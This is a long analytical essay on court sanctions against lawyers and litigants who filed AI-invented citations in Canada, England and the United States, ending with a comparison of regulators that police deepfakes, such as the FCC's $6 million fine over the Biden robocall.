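The case that led to the first penalty began with an immigration lawyer's motion to admit new evidence and extend a deadline. The court could not find several of the authorities he cited and asked for copies. He at first called them "mis-cited", and the court had to issue four directions before he admitted using Visto.ai, a research tool made for Canadian immigration lawyers, without checking the results. McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and Disclose AI Use* (2025) reports that the tool had produced two cases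 that did not exist and an invented legal test supported by a real case on another subject. In her order of April 28, 2025, Associate Judge Catharine Moore called the late disclosure an attempt to mislead the court and wrote that she might have been more sympathetic if he had explained himself when first asked.

On June 20 the court backed its notice with new practice guidelines, quoted in Bennett Jones' *AI In Canada* (2025), which warned that failure to comply could lead to a costs award or an order to show cause why the party or lawyer should not be held in contempt. Four days later, in the Federal Court's *Hussein v Minister of Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship* (2025), Moore ordered the lawyer to pay $100 personally. She wrote that the real issue was his failure to declare that he had used AI, not the use itself.

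At the 5 percent risk in the worked example on fines, a $100 penalty has an expected cost of only $5 per brief. But Moore had reasons for keeping the sum low. The lawyer had apologised and charged nothing for the work. The government's lawyers, who would receive the money, had not responded to any of the court's four directions, and she thought they should not profit from a problem they had made worse. Their silence is a bad sign for detection, because Diner had said the court hoped opposing lawyers would do most of the checking.

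In *Lloyd's Register Canada Ltd. v Choi*, decided on July 10, 2025, Justice Simon Fothergill of the Federal Court ordered Munchang Choi, a litigant without a lawyer, to pay $500 and removed his motion record from the file. Choi had earlier given a labour tribunal more than 30 authorities that AI had invented or misrepresented, and had learned of the Federal Court's notice during that case. He then cited another non-existent decision in the Federal Court, made no declaration and insisted that he had merely mistyped a reference. Fothergill contrasted him with an Ontario lawyer who had escaped a contempt finding by taking full responsibility. The difference between $100 for an apologetic lawyer and $500 for an unrepentant layman is small, but it fits Scholz's model, under which people who cooperate should pay less.

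That October, days before he retired, Crampton told a reporter that the court would not hesitate to raise costs awards or start contempt proceedings, because it could not have people "thumbing their noses" at its directions. *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers* (Schmitz, 2025) also reports his complaint that very few lawyers were declaring AI use, although more than half the room raised their hands when conference speakers asked who used it. Conference attendees may use AI more than most lawyers, and many may never have used it for a Federal Court filing. Even so, his remark suggests that four months of warnings and small penalties had not produced many declarations.

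In March 2026 the Federal Court went a good deal further, Singh (2026) reports in *Federal Court imposes solicitor-client costs over AI-hallucinated case law filing*. It ordered a national Indigenous fisheries organization and its in-house lawyer to pay solicitor-client costs, and dismissed the organization's request for more time to bring its case. These costs repay most of what the other side spent on lawyers, while an ordinary award covers only part, and Canadian judges reserve them for serious misconduct.

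The court took each of these steps after complaining that people were ignoring the previous one. This is good evidence that its judges thought guidance had failed, but much weaker evidence about whether penalties worked. The court has published no count of declarations since the first two. The 2025 penalties do not test the June 20 warning, because the immigration lawyer and Choi had both filed their papers before it. The fisheries case came later. Canadian Lawyer's *National Indigenous Fisheries Institute v. AGC et al*, which appears to describe the same dispute, dates the termination that the organization was challenging to December 10, 2025. The warning did not stop that filing, though it may have stopped others that nobody can count.

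The duty hardly changed over this period. In September 2025 the Federal Court's *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still referred parties to the 2024 notice and the video. Many immigration litigants now receive a similar direction before they reach the court, because the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Practice notice* (2026) on AI took effect in September.

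### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

English lawyers had plenty of guidance by 2025. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers (the lawyers who mostly argue cases in court), described *Mata* in a blog post in October 2023. That November, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates the solicitors who usually deal with clients and run their cases, warned about invented AI output. In January 2024 the Bar Council, which represents barristers, advised that misleading a court by accident would still count as gross negligence and might well lead to disciplinary proceedings.

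In *Ayinde v Haringey*, the High Court dealt with two cases in which lawyers had filed fabricated material despite earlier guidance. Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson heard the cases together under the *Hamid* jurisdiction, the court's power to enforce lawyers' duties to it, and gave judgment on June 6, 2025.

In the first case, Frederick Ayinde was seeking temporary housing from Haringey, a London council. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, cited five fictitious cases, one of them under the reference number of a real dispute about a charity's business rates. She also told the court that the law requires councils to house people while they review a homelessness decision, when the statute only permits it. The council's solicitor wrote in early February 2025 that he could not find the cases, and two weeks later that they did not exist. In a reply drafted by Forey,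 the law centre instructing her called the problem "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain it. Mr Justice Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each in wasted costs.

Forey denied using AI. She said the cases came from a list she had compiled from websites and since deleted on a senior colleague's advice. She later suggested that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. She also argued that real cases supported the same points, so only her citations were wrong, which the judges said showed a "worrying lack of insight". The judges thought she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it in a signed statement, and that either would be contempt.

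The judges still decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly for practical reasons. The summary procedure for contempt is poorly suited to resolving disputed facts, and proceedings against Forey alone could not examine the people who had trained and supervised her. The judges also considered that another judge had already criticised her publicly and referred her to her regulator, and that she was very junior and working beyond her competence in difficult circumstances. Their last reason was that they mainly wanted lawyers to understand the consequences of unchecked AI research. This is an odd argument for leniency, since a prosecution would have made those consequences clearer. Perhaps aware of this, the judges added that their decision was not a precedent and that others risked severe sanctions.

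The second case was a claim for £89.4 million against two Qatari companies. Of the 45 citations the claimant's side put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and many of the rest did not contain the words or support the points attributed to them. The claimant, Hamad Al-Haroun, had done the research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, had copied it into a witness statement without checking it. One of the fake cases was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge who was deciding the application. The High Court took this as a sign that Hussain had not known the citations were fake, because nobody trying to deceive her would have picked that case. Under English law, a false filing is contempt only if the person knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true, so Hussain's negligence could not put him in contempt.

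Hussain had reported himself to the SRA, apologised and withdrawn from litigation, while Forey had given no coherent explanation. The court referred both to their regulators, along with the solicitor who ran the law centre. It said that a prompt and truthful explanation should be one factor in its response, but that referral would usually be appropriate when a lawyer files false citations and a public reprimand alone would rarely be enough. A lawyer deciding whether to admit to false citations could conclude that doing so lowers the risk of contempt but does not prevent a referral.

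The judges also held that publishing guidance "on its own is insufficient". They asked the professional bodies to consider urgently what else to do, and warned that future hearings would look at whether heads of chambers and managing partners had done their part. This was a reasonable policy judgment, but the two cases are limited evidence for it. They show that guidance did not reach or persuade everyone, but lawyers who checked their citations because of it never come before a disciplinary court, so the cases can't show how many there were. More guidance on AI's reliability might not have helped Forey, who told the court she already knew that AI was not a reliable source.

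### More fakes, and a form to sign

The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals and challenges to Home Office decisions, soon reported that *Ayinde* had not stopped the citing of fictitious authorities either. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), decided in November 2025 and published the following February, three judges described a "considerable increase" in such authorities in the second half of 2025, despite wide press coverage of *Ayinde* and new guidance from the Law Society, which represents solicitors.

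The threats in *Ayinde* may have had some effect despite the rise, since more lawyers may have been using AI by then and judges may have been checking harder. The tribunal gave no figures, and nobody knows how many fakes there would have been without the judgment. The two filings before the tribunal provide little evidence either way, because one lawyer drafted his in March 2025, before *Ayinde*, and the other firm lodged its papers on June 26, less than three weeks after the judgment.

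Tahir Mohammed, the lawyer in the first case, had cited "Horleston", a supposed asylum case whose reference number belongs to an equal pay dispute. He firmly denied using AI, but after searching his browsing history he accepted that nothing else could explain the citation. His best guess was that he had clicked on Google's AI Mode by accident. When the judges tried slightly different versions of a question on Google's AI, it named several different panels of judges as having decided "Horleston". They said they would have referred Mohammed if he had not already reported himself.

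Zubair Rasheed, a solicitor, was responsible for the second case. Its grounds contained four false or badly wrong citations, one of which misdescribed a decision by Judge Blundell, the judge reading them. Rasheed blamed a part-time trainee whom he had failed to supervise while caring for his sick mother. At the hearing it emerged that the trainee was his brother, and the medical evidence did not show that their mother had been ill when the firm filed the papers. Rasheed offered to show the judges a spreadsheet of who had worked on each case, but this case was not on it, and he then gave several conflicting accounts of when staff deleted entries. The tribunal referred him to the SRA. According to the Law Gazette, the SRA will investigate both men.

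The judges held that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check his own work, because the supervisor also fails to train the junior. Deterrence is another good reason for this conclusion, since juniors often leave (Rasheed's brother already had), while the person who runs a firm will appear before the tribunal again and can make everyone at the firm check citations.

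The tribunal also changed the form that starts a judicial review. A lawyer must now sign a statement of truth that every authority cited exists, can be found from the citation given, and supports the point it is cited for. The last requirement also covers misstated holdings. A lawyer who signs the statement when an authority is fake should ordinarily expect a referral. Unlike the Canadian declaration, the statement applies to every legal representative and concerns the citations rather than the use of AI, so a lawyer cannot comply simply by not mentioning AI.

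The form's effect will depend on who signs it and how. Rasheed told the judges that a colleague had probably filled in the old form and signed it with his name. A firm that lets staff sign for each other can do the same with the new form, although its head would find it harder to claim ignorance afterwards.

### What happened to the lawyers

The deterrent effect of a referral depends on what the regulator does next and how soon. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026 and was investigating, according to ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator*. Judges continued to make referrals. Solicitor News' *Judge refers solicitors to SRA over AI-generated fake case citations* describes one in May 2026 that covered two solicitors and their firm.

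The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal can end a solicitor's career. The first contested case to reach it, *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Kumar* (2026), did not come from any of these referrals. The SRA was pursuing Abhishek Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer, over a criminal conviction for employing someone who had no right to work in Britain. In March 2026 he filed a defence that gave some cases the wrong references and cited others for points they did not support. On April 8 the SRA pointed out the errors and directed him to *Ayinde*. His reply the next day, supposedly a correction, was also AI-written and contained new errors. The SRA added the false citations to the charges.

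The tribunal struck Kumar off in August, so he went from a warning to the top of the enforcement pyramid in under five months. It said it would have struck him off for either the conviction or the citations alone. It gave very substantial weight to his having repeated the conduct after a warning, and cited deterring other lawyers as one purpose of a penalty. It did not treat simple errors in a reference number as misconduct.

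Other lawyers probably cannot infer much from this about their own risk. Kumar was representing himself, had a recent conviction for a crime closely connected with his work, and sent his fakes to the body that was prosecuting him. A solicitor with a clean record who files one fake and admits it at once is in a very different position. The tribunal also noted that nobody had previously litigated a lawyer's use of AI there, so the solicitors whom the High Court referred in June 2025 had still not had a contested hearing there nearly fourteen months later. The SRA can rebuke or fine solicitors without going to the tribunal, and barristers such as Forey answer to a different tribunal. But a penalty that may take years to arrive gives lawyers only a weak incentive to check their briefs more carefully.

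### The rules proposed in October 2026

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, consulted on AI from February 2026. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), proposed requiring no declaration for tools such as transcription and spell checking. Its final report, in October, made 15 recommendations, the main one being a new practice direction on AI. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the council decided against making lawyers declare AI use in their written arguments or name the tools they had used. The Canadian court had received two declarations under a similar rule.

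It took a stricter view of evidence. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, and experts would have to disclose if AI had done so in their reports. The stricter approach makes sense because a judge cannot look up what a witness would have said without help, the way they can look up a case.

For lawyers' own documents, the council wanted to keep relying on professional duties and regulators. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the practice direction would explain the existing sanctions for misuse without adding new ones, and that regulators should consider joint guidance and better training. This is milder than the Upper Tribunal's signed statement. It is also fairly close to the approach the High Court had called insufficient sixteen months earlier, though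 courts now refer lawyers far more readily than when the first guidance came out. The rule committee still has to draft the direction.

The working group's terms of reference did not cover litigants without lawyers, and it asked only that the council and the rule committee urgently consider guidance for them. Its chair, Sir Colin Birss, has separately suggested a strict page limit for these litigants' claims, to help judges who are struggling with the volume of AI-drafted claims.

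## The United States, where penalties came early

American courts began imposing penalties almost at once, starting with *Mata*. Rodriguez lists 50 federal cases between June 2023 and November 2025 in which judges decided whether to sanction lawyers under Rule 11 over invented material. Judges imposed Rule 11 sanctions in 43 of them, used a different power to sanction lawyers in two, and imposed no sanction in the other five. The real sanction rate is lower, because Rodriguez left out cases that ended in a warning. In *Strike 3 Holdings v. Doe* (2025), for instance, a California judge found three non-existent citations and only cautioned the lawyer.

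### Small fines, then large bills

Most of the fines were small, and they did not grow. Twenty-four orders on Rodriguez's list set a fine for a single lawyer. The median was $2,000 up to the end of May 2025 and $1,000 from July to November, and the last two fines were $500 and $250. In the earlier worked example, a $1,000 fine is just enough to make lawyers confirm that their cases exist, but not enough to make them read the cases. The highest figure, $7,500, appears twice. One was only a magistrate judge's recommendation, and the other was a fine for a lawyer in *Safe Choice v. City of Cleveland* who cited four non-existent cases, misdescribed seven real ones and repeated the misstatements at a hearing.

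The larger sums were for the other side's legal fees. No judge on the list awarded fees before May 2025, but by November about ten had. In *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, a lawyer in Florida filed papers containing invented cases and quotations in four related lawsuits. The judge made him pay $85,567.75 for all the time his opponents had spent on those filings. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, a lawyer who had used ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive put 28 false or misleading citations into eleven documents. The judge fined three lawyers a total of $6,000 and ordered their firms to pay $23,495.90 in fees and costs. Awards like these grow with the number of bad filings, as a deterrent should, but they also depend on the opposing lawyers' rates, which are unrelated to fault.

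By 2025 some judges were saying that fines had not worked. In *Mid Central Operating Engineers v. HoosierVac*, decided that May, a lawyer had cited non-existent cases in three briefs. The judge wrote that penalties on others "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent" and fined the lawyer $6,000, or $2,000 a brief. Seven months earlier, in *Mortazavi v. Booz Allen Hamilton*, a California judge had imposed a $2,500 penalty on a lawyer who cited only one fake case, along with some invented quotations. In November the judge in *Parker v. Costco* made the same complaint about earlier penalties and imposed a $3,000 fine, a reprimand and a disciplinary referral.

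### Removal from the case, and dismissal

In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama chose not to rely on fines in responding to five false citations in *Johnson v. Dunn*. The three lawyers involved worked for a prominent national firm and were representing the State of Alabama in litigation over its prisons. *Reasonable or Overreach?* (Artigliere and Hamilton, 2025) reports that one partner added citations from ChatGPT to two routine motions, against the firm's written policy, and checked none of them. The lawyer who had drafted the motions read the partner's edits for facts and grammar, then signed and filed both motions. The head of their practice group skimmed one of them. All three lawyers admitted the error, and the firm found no other fakes among the 2,400 citations it reviewed in 330 other filings.

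Judge Manasco publicly reprimanded the three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to give her decision to every client, colleague, opposing lawyer and judge in their current cases. She held that no lesser sanction would deter. She was probably right that a fine would not deter lawyers like these, because a partner in a national firm would notice having to send the decision to every client far more than a $5,000 fine.

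In December, a judge permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims in an Oregon family's dispute over a winery. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* reports that the plaintiffs' briefs in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* contained 15 fake cases and eight invented quotations, in three filings over five months. When the fakes came to light, the lawyers gave no explanation and offered to file corrections if the defendants asked for sanctions. The judge also struck out the briefs, fined the lead lawyer $15,500 and awarded the defendants legal fees. The evidence suggested that one of the plaintiffs, whom the judge called a "serial self-represented litigator", had helped to produce the fakes.

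The judge calculated the fine with a formula from the Oregon Court of Appeals, and the total is consistent with a rate of $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each invented quotation. Unlike a flat fine, a fine for each error gives lawyers a reason to check every citation. The higher rate for quotations also makes sense, because invented quotations are harder to catch. But a per-error rate alone doesn't reduce the fine for lawyers who admit their mistakes. The Oregon Court of Appeals later ordered another lawyer to pay $10,000 over a brief with both kinds of error, according to SoCal Appellate News' *AI Sanctions & Warnings! $10K in Oregon for bad AOB* (2026).

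### The appeal courts in 2026

Four federal appeals courts sanctioned lawyers for false citations in the first half of 2026. The table draws on three of the orders: the Fifth Circuit's *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), the Sixth Circuit's *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) and the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026). It also draws on two news reports, Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) and ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*.

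| Case | False material | Response when challenged | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amarsingh* (Tenth Circuit, February) | Several non-existent cases | Admitted using AI | $1,000 and a disciplinary referral |
| *Fletcher* (Fifth Circuit, February) | 16 invented quotations and five other misstatements | Blamed public legal databases | $2,500 |
| *Whiting* (Sixth Circuit, March) | More than two dozen false citations and statements of fact, in three appeals | Refused to answer the court's questions | $15,000 for each of two lawyers, the opponents' legal fees, double costs and a referral to the chief judge |
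| *LNU* (Ninth Circuit, June) | Two non-existent cases, false quotations and misdescribed cases, with similar errors in other appeals | Blamed typing errors and denied using AI | $2,500 for each of two lawyers and six months' suspension from the court |

Heather Hersh, the lawyer in *Fletcher*, said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges searched the case summaries on the free sites she named and found none of the quotations. They wrote that they would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. Earlier leniency had evidently not deterred her. In June 2025 a magistrate judge had found her reckless in an unrelated case but ordered no fine, trusting that she had learned the importance of diligence and candour.

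The Sixth Circuit gave two reasons for choosing $15,000 in *Whiting*. The misconduct ran through three appeals, and the continuing stream of cases showed that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". Those cases show that small fines don't stop everyone, but they don't show that larger ones would work better. The records of the two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, also give little reason to think so. Tennessee's supreme court had publicly censured Egli in 2017 for lack of candour. In August 2025, while the two were briefing these appeals, a district court suspended Irion for five years for lying to it. If that suspension didn't make him careful, a $15,000 fine probably won't.

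The lawyers in *LNU*, Mike Sethi and William Rounds, left the legal arguments in their briefs to law graduates who were not yet licensed, and did not normally check the cases cited. When Sethi noticed two non-existent cases, he called them "typographical errors" and asked to replace them with real cases that had similar names but did not support his points. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded minutes later that it was possible. Even after the judges ordered an explanation, Sethi replaced two more invented citations in another appeal and described them only as errors. The judges said the penalty was severe because of this repeated lack of candour. The lawyers' firm mainly handles immigration cases, so six months away from the appeal court may well cost it more than the fines.

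In *LNU*, the government's lawyers did not point out the fakes in their answering brief, although opponents are supposed to be the main check on false citations. Opponents may also file fakes themselves. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, decided five days later, both sides had filed citations that AI invented. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the judge removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from her Mississippi district for two years.

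These courts punished lawyers for filing false material, not for using AI itself. The Ninth Circuit said that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false brief, however it was produced. A California appeal court took the same view in December 2025 when it ordered a lawyer to pay $7,500, according to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025). LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the *Whiting* judges never found that AI had produced the fakes. Judges therefore don't have to settle which software a lawyer used, whereas the Canadian declaration depends on it.

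The 2026 opinions also give advice. The Ninth Circuit told lawyers who discover a fake to alert the court and their opponent immediately, describe the error and explain how it arose. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* reports that in April the Sixth Circuit listed six steps for lawyers who use AI. Canadian and English lawyers had guidance before they faced penalties, but American lawyers have learned much of what courts expect through decisions that punished other lawyers.

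Heavy penalties have not become the norm. In May 2026 a federal judge in California fined a lawyer $1,001 and ordered further training, according to Mealey's *Attorney Hit With $1,001 Sanction, CLE For Fake Citations* (2026). Two of the latest orders differ widely. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers in Delaware. A third lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it, paid nothing. In New York, a judge who had already imposed sanctions that ended a case ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had uncovered his fake citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* says he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

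### What moves a penalty up or down

The number of fakes often affects the penalty less than what lawyers do after someone finds them. Hersh paid $2,500 for 21 errors, the same as the lawyer in *Mortazavi*, who had cited one non-existent case.

The broadest evidence comes from *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026), which reviewed 100 recent US cases involving lawyers from a public database of court decisions on AI fabrications. Nearly every error that mattered greatly to the case brought a serious consequence. Serious consequences were also substantially more common when lawyers misled the court, blamed others, repeated the conduct or added new errors after being caught. They were much less common when lawyers promptly admitted the problem.

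This pattern matches the recommendation from Scholz's model, but it doesn't prove that candour led to the lighter penalties. Lawyers who confess quickly may also have made smaller mistakes, and a judge who has decided on a harsh penalty has good reason to write at length about the lawyer's evasions. On the other hand, when a lawyer withdraws fabricated material before any judge notices, there is no decision for a database to record, so a sample like Feldman's may miss the cases where candour helped most.

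Two Oregon cases a month apart show how widely sanctions can differ. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, a firm that had filed two fake citations admitted it promptly, proposed its own remedies and received no sanction. The lawyers in *Couvrette* had filed far more fakes, but NWSidebar also notes that the judge remarked on the lead lawyer's "total lack of remorse".

### When a judge must find bad faith

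The Second Circuit's strict test for sanctions that a judge raises on his or her own initiative comes from *In re Pennie & Edmonds* (2003), which arose from a trademark dispute over pasta sauce. A law firm had let its client swear to a version of events that other evidence strongly discredited. The trial judge sanctioned the firm without being asked to, and the Second Circuit reversed him. It relied partly on the fact that lawyers get no period to withdraw a filing when the judge raises sanctions. It also cited a 1993 note by the rule's drafters, which said that judges would ordinarily issue such orders only in situations "akin to a contempt of court".

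Judge Underhill dissented. He read the note as a prediction of how judges would use the power, not a limit on when they could use it. He also pointed out that the drafters had dropped a bad-faith test in 1983 because it made judges reluctant to impose sanctions. Judges had in fact rarely sanctioned anyone under Rule 11 in its first forty years.

Because of this test, the extremely careless lawyer in *United States v. Cohen* was not sanctioned. In 2025 another New York judge followed *Cohen* in *Hall v. Academy Charter School*, which also involved three fake citations. A Louisiana lawyer who submitted three fake citations that month paid $1,000, because judges there ask only whether the conduct was reasonable.

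Fewer lawyers have escaped sanctions under the test than this contrast suggests. On Rodriguez's list, two of the eight cases from courts in the Second Circuit ended without a sanction, compared with three of the 42 from elsewhere. Judges who want to penalize a lawyer can often infer bad faith from a complete failure to check, as Castel did. The numbers are small, though, and they exclude any case in which a judge didn't order an explanation because the test seemed too strict.

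Bad faith also matters outside the Second Circuit, because some of the heaviest sanctions rest on a court's inherent power to protect its own proceedings. Rule 11 does not cover motions about discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial), so Judge Manasco had to use the inherent power in *Johnson* and find conduct "tantamount to bad faith". The Sixth Circuit used the same power for the fines in *Whiting*, since its rule on frivolous appeals allows only fees and costs. The court's test for bad faith requires an improper motive, which it found partly in the lawyers' attempt to win a result that the real law did not support. By that reasoning, almost anyone who relies on an invented case has an improper motive, and carelessness can no longer be distinguished from bad faith. The judges did not need this reasoning, because the lawyers' defiance of a direct order was much better evidence of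 bad faith.

### The case against harsh sanctions

Artigliere, a retired judge, and Hamilton, a law professor, think *Johnson* went too far. The motions stated the law correctly, and the opponent lost little beyond the time it took to spot the errors. Two of the three lawyers had trusted an experienced colleague and did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. Judges have also withdrawn orders with false citations, and hardly anyone calls that bad faith. Artigliere and Hamilton also doubt that the number of known fakes is alarming when American courts receive millions of filings a year, and they worry that fear of sanctions will put lawyers off useful tools. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, agrees that there has been "an overreaction by a lot of judges".

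They propose that judges score each case as high, medium or low on four things: harm, each lawyer's culpability, candour and repair, and the need for deterrence. Low scores would lead to a correction, payment of the opponent's fees or training. Only high scores on several of the four would justify removal from the case or a referral. For comparison, they cite *In re Martin*, decided five days before *Johnson*, in which a bankruptcy judge imposed a $5,500 fine and a training course for similar errors.

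Their argument is weakest on harm, which is usually small only because someone catches the fake in time. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, nobody noticed in time that an order prepared by the husband's lawyer relied on non-existent cases. The trial judge signed it, and the wife had to appeal to get it overturned. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, Michael Wilner, a retired judge deciding a dispute within the case, admitted that fake authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he looked them up. If penalties depended only on the harm that occurred, lawyers would be punished lightly whenever someone else caught their errors.

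The comparison with judges' own mistakes is fairer, but it may only show that courts should take those mistakes more seriously too. Trust in a colleague isn't much of an excuse for the lawyer who signs a brief either. If it were, a firm could avoid sanctions by having several people handle each brief.

Artigliere and Hamilton have a strong case on candour, however. The lawyers in *Johnson* admitted the error and their firm searched for others, yet they lost the case and had to tell every client about their misconduct. Hersh misled three appeal judges and paid $2,500. Lawyers who compare the two could conclude that honesty brings no benefit. Wilner's approach in *Lacey* preserved the incentive to be honest. He wrote that strong deterrence was needed, refused the order the plaintiff wanted and made two law firms pay $31,000, but declined to penalize or even name the individual lawyers because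 their apologies were full and sincere. Penalizing firms also makes sense because they decide whether anyone has time to check.

The scoring system would make judges explain their decisions, but it might not make those decisions consistent. In *Johnson*, Judge Manasco could have scored culpability high because the partner ignored a written policy, and deterrence high because she believed earlier fines had failed. Those scores could have led to the same sanction, removal from the case.

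### Would new rules help?

In *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* (2024), Jessica Gunder predicted that courts would not sanction fictitious AI output unless lawyers knew it was false or were deliberately indifferent to obvious facts. Rodriguez's list suggests that she was too pessimistic, since most of the lawyers on it received sanctions, often for failing to check. Gunder also objected that Rule 11 excludes discovery, gives filers 21 days to withdraw a paper and creates procedural hurdles to sanctions. *Johnson* confirmed the problem with discovery, though the judge found another way to punish the lawyers. The withdrawal period has mattered less than she feared, because judges raised the issue themselves in all 50 cases.

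Rodriguez thinks Rule 11 can work if its drafters make four changes.

Official guidance could define a reasonable inquiry by saying that lawyers must confirm that each authority exists and supports the point, review any AI-written argument for logic and merit, and not delegate these duties. This would take little effort and would help to settle cases like *Cohen*, where one lawyer relied on another. But courts have already said most of it, and guidance can't do much about a firm where nobody reads the cases. The lawyers in *LNU* had their own rule against using AI but didn't enforce it.

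Applying the reasonable-lawyer test throughout would have exposed the lawyers in *Cohen* and *Hall* to sanctions, and it would make results in New York more like those elsewhere. However, the draft wording is too broad, because it covers every sanction that a judge raises unprompted, including one over the kind of bold argument, based on real cases, that the Second Circuit wanted to protect. Limiting the change to invented authorities would avoid this.

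Rodriguez's draft would end the 21-day withdrawal period for fakes. The concern is that a lawyer could file invented cases, withdraw them when an opponent complains, and do the same in the next brief because no judge found out. This is a real weakness, since penalties that rise with repetition depend on a record. But abolishing the period would remove a guaranteed reward for prompt correction, because the draft says only that judges "may" take a withdrawal into account. It might be better to keep the protection for a first withdrawal but require the filer to tell the court. The draft's scope is also unclear. The proposed text covers non-existent authorities, while Rodriguez's explanatory note adds false quotations and other misstatements of law. The difference matters because the Fifth Circuit thinks that false quotations from real cases are now a common form of the problem.

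**Letting judges award fees on their own initiative** looks the most useful of the four. It would pay opponents for finding fakes, which would raise both the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. Some judges already do this under other powers, or by reading Rule 11 generously. The main risk is that a lawyer with one fake citation could owe more than a lawyer with twenty, because the first had a more expensive opponent. Judges could avoid that by limiting the award to the time spent on the false material. Winners also have to collect the money, and the New York lawyers who were owed $39,000 found that difficult.

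Rodriguez's draft leaves the exclusion for discovery in place, so a case like *Johnson* would still fall outside Rule 11.

### Litigants without lawyers

Rule 11 applies to people who represent themselves, and the Fifth Circuit noted in *Fletcher* that they are not immune from sanctions. Its example was *Ferris v. Amazon.com Services* (2025), in which a Mississippi judge ordered a self-represented plaintiff to pay Amazon's costs of responding to his invented citations. The judge complained that one side can now produce "a fake legal brief at the click of a button", leaving the other side and the court to work out which parts are true.

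There is much less evidence on how judges treat self-represented litigants than on how they treat lawyers, partly because the surveys by Rodriguez and Feldman cover only lawyers. Judges have good reasons to treat the two groups differently. What counts as a reasonable inquiry under Rule 11 depends on the circumstances, so self-represented litigants' lack of legal training and access to legal databases can count in their favour. A fee award that a law firm could absorb might also ruin an individual or go unpaid.

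Courts can rarely seek professional discipline against people who represent themselves. The Tenth Circuit could refer Kusmin Amarsingh to Maryland's disciplinary authorities because she was a lawyer pursuing her own claims against an airline. Dismissal is easier to justify against self-represented litigants than against those with lawyers, because it falls on the person who filed the fakes. A judge can therefore reasonably warn a first-time litigant who made an honest mistake and dismiss the claim of one who keeps filing fakes after the warning. Experience can also count against a litigant. It seems to have done so in *Couvrette*, where the judge dismissed the claims of a plaintiff who had often gone to court without a lawyer.

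## Agencies that police synthetic media, and what they do before they fine

Agencies that police deepfakes (images, audio or video that AI has made or altered to imitate a real person) often have to identify someone before they can act, and that person may live abroad. A judge who finds a fabricated citation, by contrast, knows who signed the filing. Agencies can sometimes choose whether to pursue the person who made the material, the platform that carried it or the company that built the tool. The five agencies below have dealt with synthetic media since 2023, and they began in very different ways.

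| Agency | Rule | First step | First penalty | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | No false caller ID with intent to defraud or harm | Proposed fine, May 23, 2024 | $6 million for the caller, September 26, 2024 | Four months |
| Australia's eSafety Commissioner | No posting of intimate images, real or fake, without consent | Removal notice, May 5, 2023 | Two fines of A$3,300, May 23, 2023; A$343,500 from a court, September 26, 2025 | 18 days; nearly 29 months |
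| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request | Grace period, May 2025 to May 2026 | None apparent | Not applicable |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Platforms must assess and limit the risk of illegal content | Contact with X, January 5, 2026 | None by October 14, 2026 | Over nine months, still open |
| European Commission | The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks of their services | Investigation of Grok on X | None by December 3, 2026 | Still open |

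### A fine as the first step

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls. Fortune (2024) reports that they appeared to come from the personal phone of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The FCC (2024) proposed a $6 million fine that May and imposed the full amount in September in its final order, *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024).

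Kramer's offence was using a false phone number, and it would have been the same offence if a human impressionist had voiced the calls. The Truth in Caller ID Act, quoted in Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*, forbids knowingly sending misleading caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully gain something. The FCC therefore had no new rule to explain, and callers did not need time to learn that they shouldn't pretend to call from someone else's phone.

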